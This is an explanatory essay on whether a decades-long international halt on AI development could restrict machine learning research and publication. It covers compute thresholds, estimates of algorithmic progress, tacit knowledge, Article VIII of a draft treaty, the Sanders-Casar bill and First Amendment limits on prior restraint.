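# Controlling machine learning expertise and publication during a decades-long halt on AI development

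## Why would a long halt on AI have to control knowledge as well as chips?

A halt on AI is an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, though people could keep using existing systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training worldwide, potentially for decades.

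Supporters would use that much time in several ways. Scher and colleagues want it mainly for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, because nobody knows how hard that problem is and a five-year pause might not be enough. They also want to give governments years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. The newsletter essay *What happens after we stop AI* puts social reform ahead of technical research. Some hope that another route to greater intelligence will mature first. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, favours biotechnology that would make future researchers far smarter. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes simulating a human brain on a computer, which its author expects to succeed only if work on superintelligence stops for a long time.

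A halt of this kind is meant to end. *If Anyone Builds It* says that AI research "probably can't be stopped completely" and that someone will eventually find much more efficient methods. Controls on knowledge therefore have to slow research enough to delay those methods until the halt ends. How much they must slow it depends on how AI improves.

### Compute, algorithms and data

A model's capability depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, and a model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Data are the text and other material on which the model trains. Algorithms are the methods used to build it, such as the network design and the training procedure. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that a developer can reach the same capability with less training compute. According to the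 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year in recent years, while algorithmic efficiency has grown 2x to 6x a year and the size of training datasets 2.5x a year.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, which takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the top freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Halt proposals therefore focus on training.

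Chips are physical objects that governments can count. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 computing operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip for AI, outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own them.

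Unlike chips, methods don't pass through a bottleneck. They spread through papers and code, and partly as tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice. They are also harder to take back, because inspectors can seize a hidden cluster years after someone built it but can't make people forget a training method. Barnett, one of Scher's co-authors, rates a failure to keep track of chips as "difficult" to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible".

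### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue for it because both more compute and better algorithms make AI more capable, so a treaty that capped only compute would still allow AI to improve through better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues base most of their case on steady, cumulative improvement in algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell nearly threefold a year. If that continued, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary home computers became a concern. Scher and colleagues doubt that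 anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho's team that the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models, cut the compute requirement by about 7.2x, or nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body could plan for a steady 3x a year by lowering its thresholds on a schedule, but a jump might come without warning.

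The remaining worry is that researchers could find a way to build AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that it would need little compute from the start. Limits on chips would do almost nothing to stop this. Barnett treats it as a more speculative danger than ordinary algorithmic progress, and there is no historical rate for projecting when such a method might appear.

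### Ten years of algorithmic progress

Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 10^24 FLOP today, the level at which the treaty's prohibition begins. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the sixteen chips that anyone may own would take about two years to train the model. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, to 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The same sixteen chips could then train the model in about 18 minutes.

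The treaty requires neither approval nor monitoring for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. The capabilities that worry its drafters probably take more compute than that today. The largest training runs have likely passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over eight years.

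But the 3x figure is old, and most newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the literature again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess was about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, including the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a useful one. Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), got 16x or 60x for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still puts the rate near 3x, partly because falling prices for a fixed test score, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, suggest about the same rate.

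| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after ten years for what takes 10^24 FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s | Years until what takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | Never |
| 2x (low end of Ho's 2026 range) | 10^21 FLOP | 17 hours | 13 |
| 3x (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP | 18 minutes | 8 |
| 10x (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 10^14 FLOP | 0.006 seconds | 4 |

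The 10x row cannot be right as a forecast. Researchers use 10^14 FLOP for toy models with a million or two parameters, and nothing suggests that such a model could ever have the abilities of a modern one. The trend must flatten at some unknown point. The other rows share its assumptions in milder form. They extrapolate a rate measured while the field was growing fast, with ever larger experiments and fairly open publication, to a decade in which experiments would have to stay small. They also assume that chips are fully used. At half use, which Scher and colleagues assume when estimating the cost of training runs, every time in the table doubles.

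The calculation also omits improvements in hardware. Compute per dollar has improved about 1.5x a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Ten more years at that rate would cut the price of the permitted sixteen-chip cluster from $500,000 to under $9,000, which is one reason the draft treaty also restricts chip research.

Part of the measured gain also comes from data. Epoch AI describes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the compute. Distillation lets developers with smaller clusters reproduce an existing capability, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the original. Under a halt, some of the progress in the table would therefore spread today's abilities more widely without producing the stronger systems the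 halt is meant to prevent. This is reassuring only if the models that exist when the halt begins are safe to spread.

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and published estimates range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Most recently, METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the results, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Globaia also reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR attributes most of it to AI systems that help with the research.

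### Would limits on chips slow the research anyway?

A treaty might not need to police research if research stalls without large computers. The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who tried in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which inventions produced the gains Ho's team had measured, a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

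They began by removing modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2x. All the tested improvements together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, improved it by 7.9x, and generous allowances for better data and other untested changes brought the total to about 76x. That left a factor of hundreds in the supposed progress unexplained.

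Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers depends on scale. The transformer's advantage was 7.9x at an easy performance target and 29x at a harder one, and it kept growing with scale. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350x. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data added 3.7x, also mainly at large scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this account, progress came mostly from a couple of very good ideas that yielded larger gains as computers grew, rather than from new efficiencies found every year. A cap on compute "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress, therefore, even without a ban on research.

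Other work has reached similar conclusions. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5x gain from algorithmic improvements that all developers shared. But it also found that the compute developers need for a given capability differs by up to 61x, and concluded that technical know-how matters most for building the same capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. This is a serious problem for a regime that depends on compute thresholds, because developers with enough know-how could reach restricted capabilities while staying below them.

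Gundlach's result warrants caution. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate from them by several orders of magnitude. Ho's team had looked for the same effect in their historical data and judged it negligible. Gundlach's experiments also did not vary the training data or include the reasoning training of recent years. In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

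The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so a better algorithm helps at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that Gundlach and colleagues have refuted this model, and offers C = min(A, T) × T as an extreme alternative. Under this alternative, once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, so a cap on chips would be enough. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If so, thirty years of small computers would give them strong reason to look for methods suited to small scale instead.

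Gundlach's findings also make sudden jumps look more important. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains. At 2017 compute levels it gave a gain of about 77x, ten times the figure Scher and colleagues quote. An idea with such a large effect might look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a cap on compute could hide its value for years. But the cap could not prevent someone from having the idea, and a single violator with a large hidden cluster would then gain the most from it.

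Suppose, though, that Gundlach and colleagues are right and the next decade brings an efficiency gain of only 100x, their ceiling for small-scale gains between 2012 and 2023. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22, about a week's work for sixteen H100s. To keep a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today above the 10^24 line for thirty years, efficiency could improve by no more than 100x in that time, or one doubling every four and a half years. The historical rate of 3x a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and even the small-scale rate from Gundlach's work is a doubling about every twenty months. Chip limits alone may provide much of the necessary slowdown, but on these figures they would not provide all of it. Governments could lower the thresholds instead, but not very far before they reach private equipment, because sixteen H100s already equal only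 about 50 to 160 home computers by MIRI's comparison of an H100 with consumer hardware.

### A slower pace instead of a halt

Many people who take the risks seriously reject a halt. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He proposes rules for slowing down instead, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help build its successor.

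The point about authoritarian states is mainly an argument against a halt by one country. Scher and colleagues agree that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why they want both governments in the treaty. The main dispute is over how long it will take to make AI safe. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The group estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

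A short slowdown requires much less control over research than a long halt. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, then after two years developers need only a ninth of the compute to reach the same capability, and officials could compensate by lowering the compute threshold from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP. At 10x a year, they would have to lower it to 10^22 FLOP, which is harder but imaginable. Barnett, however, thinks that governments would probably need at least some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

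## What do machine learning experts know, and where is that knowledge held?

How far restrictions on research could reach depends on the form the knowledge takes. Explicit knowledge is written down in papers, code or manuals, and others can copy it without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge includes judgement and practical skill, and people pass it on mostly by working together.

The idea that scientists have tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), who had studied one case closely, reported that researchers had since traced the influence of tacit knowledge in fields as different as nuclear weapons development and veterinary surgery.

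### How laboratories learned to build the TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) follows a new type of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to the British groups that wanted one. The Canadians first ran a TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser early in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost only about £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built a simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each.

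Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff. Even then, first attempts often failed because the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow the equations found this impossible, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

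The papers left out some explicit knowledge because people chose to withhold it. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Authors can choose to publish such knowledge at any time. A later article gave scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Staff at an American laboratory who set out to build a laser from it still began by telephoning the authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

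The delays in this case were short, although a supporter of a halt might take it as evidence that banning collaboration would do more than banning papers. Eighteen months after the announcement, seven British laboratories had a TEA laser or were working on one. Two years of classification gave the Canadians only a small lead, since a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind them in building the more advanced version. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything about it.

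### Where machine learning knowledge sits

Machine learning depends less on personal contact than laser-building did, because a program is a complete description of what the computer must do, and an exact copy of it generally works. Machine learning researchers can put in a file much of what laser builders could show only in person.

Papers and textbooks are the most widespread form of this knowledge. Governments could not withdraw them, because there are copies in libraries and on private computers all over the world, but they could stop new publications. Papers also go out of date slowly, since an accurate description of the transformer will still be accurate in thirty years.

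Public code is equally hard to withdraw, since people who have downloaded it would keep their copies after the hosting sites took it down. But it ages faster than papers do, because programs depend on other software and on particular chips, and stop working when these change unless somebody maintains them.

Nobody can take back open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) either. These models now become outdated quickly because better ones replace them. A halt would stop the replacements, so the last models released before it would remain among the best available for decades. They also hold knowledge of machine learning methods, which they can explain to whoever runs them.

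Unpublished company methods are the only large body of explicit knowledge that governments might still withdraw. They are in the code, experiment records and internal documents of a few companies, and officials could seal or delete these. Former staff would still remember the main ideas, however, and inspectors might learn the methods they are meant to contain. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

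The rest is the judgement of people who have carried out large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes practitioners' reports that many ideas which do well in small experiments scale poorly. Someone therefore has to choose which small results deserve an expensive test. Experienced researchers also decide when to abandon an experiment, and whether to risk an untried method in a training run that would be very costly to repeat.

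Company spending suggests how valuable this judgement is. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They still have to find out for themselves what works, even though they can read published papers and study how their rivals' models behave.

Governments cannot take this kind of judgement away from people, but they can stop them from using it and wait for it to fade, however long that takes. Breaking up teams might speed this up. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book, Collins later argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to groups. If so, no member of a dispersed team could rebuild alone what the team knew.

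Some judgement also becomes explicit knowledge over time. Researchers now fit formulas called scaling laws to a series of small training runs and use them to plan larger ones. Once someone publishes such a formula, a newcomer can apply it without the experience that went into it.

### How much compute a new idea takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how far chip limits would hold back new ideas. It estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. Barnett listed 36 innovations that these models or their predecessors used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper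 that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. A cap on total compute at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would also have ruled out only about half. Scher puts that level at around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about 35 hours at full use. The draft treaty would leave both eight H100s and 10^21 FLOP unmonitored.

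All the experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. The sixteen H100s that anyone may keep under the treaty could repeat them in about 42 minutes.

A quarter of the innovations used negligible compute. Many of these were ways to do the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about fifty H100s to test. A limit on the size of training runs would not have stopped it, but a limit on how many chips people may own would have.

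Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" algorithmic progress. This is compatible with what Gundlach and colleagues found, though the two seem to conflict. Barnett measured how much compute it took to develop ideas, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much ideas helped at different scales. Under a cap, experienced judgement would become more valuable, because it can partly replace the large experiments that show which ideas matter.

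Innovation probably takes more compute than Barnett's figures show, because they leave out failed experiments, early exploration, later work that confirmed a method at scale, and the earlier research on which each paper built. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5x a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1x. If that growth continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, far more than the treaty would leave unmonitored.

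But much of that growth may reflect how much compute researchers had. Barnett expects that with less compute they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The sample also contains nothing from closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and nothing on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Post-training has generally used less compute than pretraining, so new methods there may take less compute to develop, although companies now spend more on it than they used to.

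### How many people have the knowledge

Scher and colleagues collected rough figures for several groups, shown below with their basis.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to lead the development of a frontier model | Under 150 | One executive's opinion in a 2025 interview |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models contain 2,708 names; the rest is an allowance for other companies |
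| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source given |
| Employees of major chip companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies, 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face; 4.8 million students of a popular online course |

The smallest figure comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said the number of people Luan would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" was "sub-150". This is a personal impression that reflects reputation as well as ability, so it probably leaves out people who could do the work but have never had the chance.

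The figure of 5,000 has a firmer basis, though the contributor lists behind it vary widely in length. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors, while the papers on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 list 199 and 168. Companies may just differ in whom they credit. But if the Chinese lists are nearly complete, a government that wanted to break the treaty could staff a capable project with fewer than 200 people.

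The conference figure is the least reliable, because attendance totals can count the same person at several events and include many people who do not work on general-purpose AI. Scher later settled on tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers.

The groups that a halt would have to control depend on what it is meant to prevent. People who can direct a very large training run are few enough for governments to know by name, interview regularly and perhaps pay to do something else. Barnett's results suggest that many more people could invent a useful method, since about half of the innovations needed only a few chips and some skill in running experiments. Tens of thousands of people may already have that skill, and universities train more every year.

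### What company secrecy has achieved

AI companies already hide many of their methods for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and made researchers obtain several approvals before publishing (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that the rules would stifle innovation (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025), which would be the purpose of such rules during a halt.

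Younger companies publish even less. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news article (许, 2026), describes a study of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, and his colleagues counted papers on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, and together the companies produced one in every thousand AI papers of 2025. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had five or more such papers.

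The count omits blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work and which can give little detail about methods. Anthropic and xAI do not disclose enough for Scher and colleagues to count their technical contributors. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they feared for their trade secrets.

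Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says that AI companies gain little from publishing their research, whereas drug companies can patent what they publish. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer has become the standard warning against publishing. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it.

Secrecy has not kept competitors far behind. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI, which describes both cases, lists gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information as ways methods spread. It also suggests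 that news of a success is useful in itself, because rivals then know that the effort will succeed. British physicists had similarly learned from a short magazine item that a TEA laser was possible.

Open developers have kept up with much less compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Shared research helped, as only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, but it has not closed since. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that open models still trailed the best closed ones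 by a roughly constant lag, and quoted the head of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

Epoch AI thinks that compute explains most of the remaining gap, and that copying methods would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in chips. The companies that caught up quickly also had ample money, could hire from one another, and could train on the output of their rivals' models. A halt would take away most of the money and chips, and could make sharing a secret method a crime, so copying should become much slower. But even if it became ten times slower, the American lead of about six months would grow only to five years, and a halt has to last for decades.

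## What would be forbidden, and could the law forbid it?

Companies keep their research secret by choice, and they stop whenever publishing is more profitable. A halt would need rules that also bind universities, hobbyists and companies that would rather publish. Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most complete set of such rules.

### What Article VIII covers

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make violations of the treaty harder to detect. It covers improvements that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to build it, as well as methods for training AI on scattered machines outside monitored facilities or for evading the compute thresholds. The remaining restrictions cover better ways to make AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient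 ones. More efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent banned research. Article VIII does not assign any of its categories to either class, so a laboratory could not tell from the treaty alone whether a chip design project would be monitored or banned.

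Governments would also have to avoid helping banned research elsewhere. Article VIII lists funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and arranging collaboration. The list is long because researchers could otherwise split a project between countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping the part in its own country.

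Research on specific applications is exempt if it does not advance general capabilities. The examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling, robots for particular tasks and scientific discovery. The last is an odd inclusion, because an AI system that could make discoveries across the sciences would be close to what the treaty is meant to prevent.

How much the article forbids depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". In their commentary, Scher and colleagues go further and write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better ways of running finished models. The broader ban makes more sense because small gains multiply. Few people would call a 20% cut in training compute dramatic, but 21 such cuts would reduce it by a factor of about 100, which is roughly all the progress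 that the treaty's thresholds could accommodate in thirty years.

Governments might also restrict fields outside machine learning if those fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The commentary mentions brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms, older rule-based methods and connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells.

### Three cases at the boundary

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model. Supporters of a halt generally want more of it, because it might show whether a model pursues what its makers intend. Suppose a team discovers that part of a network contributes nothing during training, and that leaving it out halves the compute needed. Article VIII restricts research based on its effect, whatever its purpose, and has no exemption for safety work. If the division considers a halving dramatic, the discovery becomes restricted research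 as soon as the team understands it.

The team could not easily publish the safety finding and hold back the rest, because they are the same fact. The sensible outcome would be to give the result controlled status and share it only with vetted safety researchers. But that would partly close the field of safety research, and some teams would avoid good questions for fear of finding an answer they could not publish.

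The medical exemption is harder to apply than it looks. A hospital group might build a model that reads scans as well as the best existing one but takes a tenth of the compute to train. If the gain comes from better-labelled scans, it is of little use for general-purpose AI and the exemption applies. If it comes from a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, the same optimiser might also reduce the compute needed to train language models. The hospital group would then have to show that its method does not work outside medicine, perhaps by running an experiment that the treaty forbids.

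The rules on training create another obstacle for the hospital. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and to treat any novel method as evidence of restricted research. The hospital could therefore be suspected of restricted research the first time its exempt invention was used at that scale, although nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

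A university course on large-scale training would mostly teach methods that were public before the halt. Article VIII restricts improvements to general training methods, so lectures on the transformer or on scaling laws appear lawful. Lectures on decentralised training are riskier, because the clause on that subject refers to methods rather than improvements and might include published ones. Coursework could also breach the article, since a lecturer who asks students to beat a standard training recipe on eight H100s is supervising research into better training methods, on hardware that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

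The practical judgement that students gain is probably the most important part of such a course, and Article VIII as drafted leaves most of that unrestricted. The division could redraw the boundary to cover it. But inspectors and alignment researchers need the same training, and after twenty or thirty years without it, few people would be able to do either job.

### The treaty draft that accompanies the book

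*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and uses the same main compute thresholds. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes network designs, optimisers, the selection and generation of data, and ways of spreading training across chips, but leaves out techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as writing better prompts. The commentary by Scher and colleagues would restrict some work of that kind, because it also covers the algorithms used when a finished model runs.

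The book's draft also lets one official, the Director-General of the new agency, change the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could decide by majority if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council would begin with only the United States and China. Under both drafts, foreign governments would help decide what an American scientist may publish.

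Exceptions for large training runs would be harder to get. The council could allow medical, self-driving or safety projects to exceed 10^24 FLOP, but only by a two-thirds vote.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent American bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, takes a different approach. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

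The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

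These prohibitions concern AI systems. Publishing and teaching appear in neither Schlangen's list of acts nor the sponsors' summary. A researcher who found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute could apparently publish it, if nobody had built a forbidden system along the way. The bill is therefore a much weaker control on algorithmic progress than Article VIII. It is stricter about possession, because anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model with one of the six traits would seem to be breaking the law.

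Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw systems for harm they might do. The article also argues that it would outlaw systems already in use, because the bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, only once and never defines it. Its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

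The complaint about harm is the weakest of these, since governments already restrict who may possess nuclear material and dangerous pathogens without waiting for an accident. The point about existing systems is more serious. Sponsors who want a pause might accept that it affects today's leading models, but a pause on developing new systems is different from making it a crime to possess old ones. The recklessness standard would be particularly hard on researchers, who often can't tell whether a model has a dangerous trait until they build and test it.

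Some supporters of strong regulation also think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill's sponsors want the United States to seek agreements with other countries, but the domestic ban would take effect without them.

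The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When asked in a November interview how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, so later bills may use its definitions even if it fails.

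### Could an American court stop a paper from appearing?

Even if the United States joined a treaty, the Constitution might prevent it from enforcing Article VIII at home. In Reid v. Covert (1957), Supreme Court justices concluded that a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, a government order not to publish something. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would damage national security.

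*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how these rules would apply to AI and concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, is not an opponent of restrictions. A law that classified such research and blocked its release would be a "classic" prior restraint. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

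The closest test came in 1979, when The Progressive, an American magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. But under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block the article, and Judge Robert Warren did.

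Warren reasoned that wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation, after which nobody would have any rights to exercise. He did not think that readers could build a bomb from the article, but it was enough for him that it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case, partly because Congress had passed a law on this specific kind of information.

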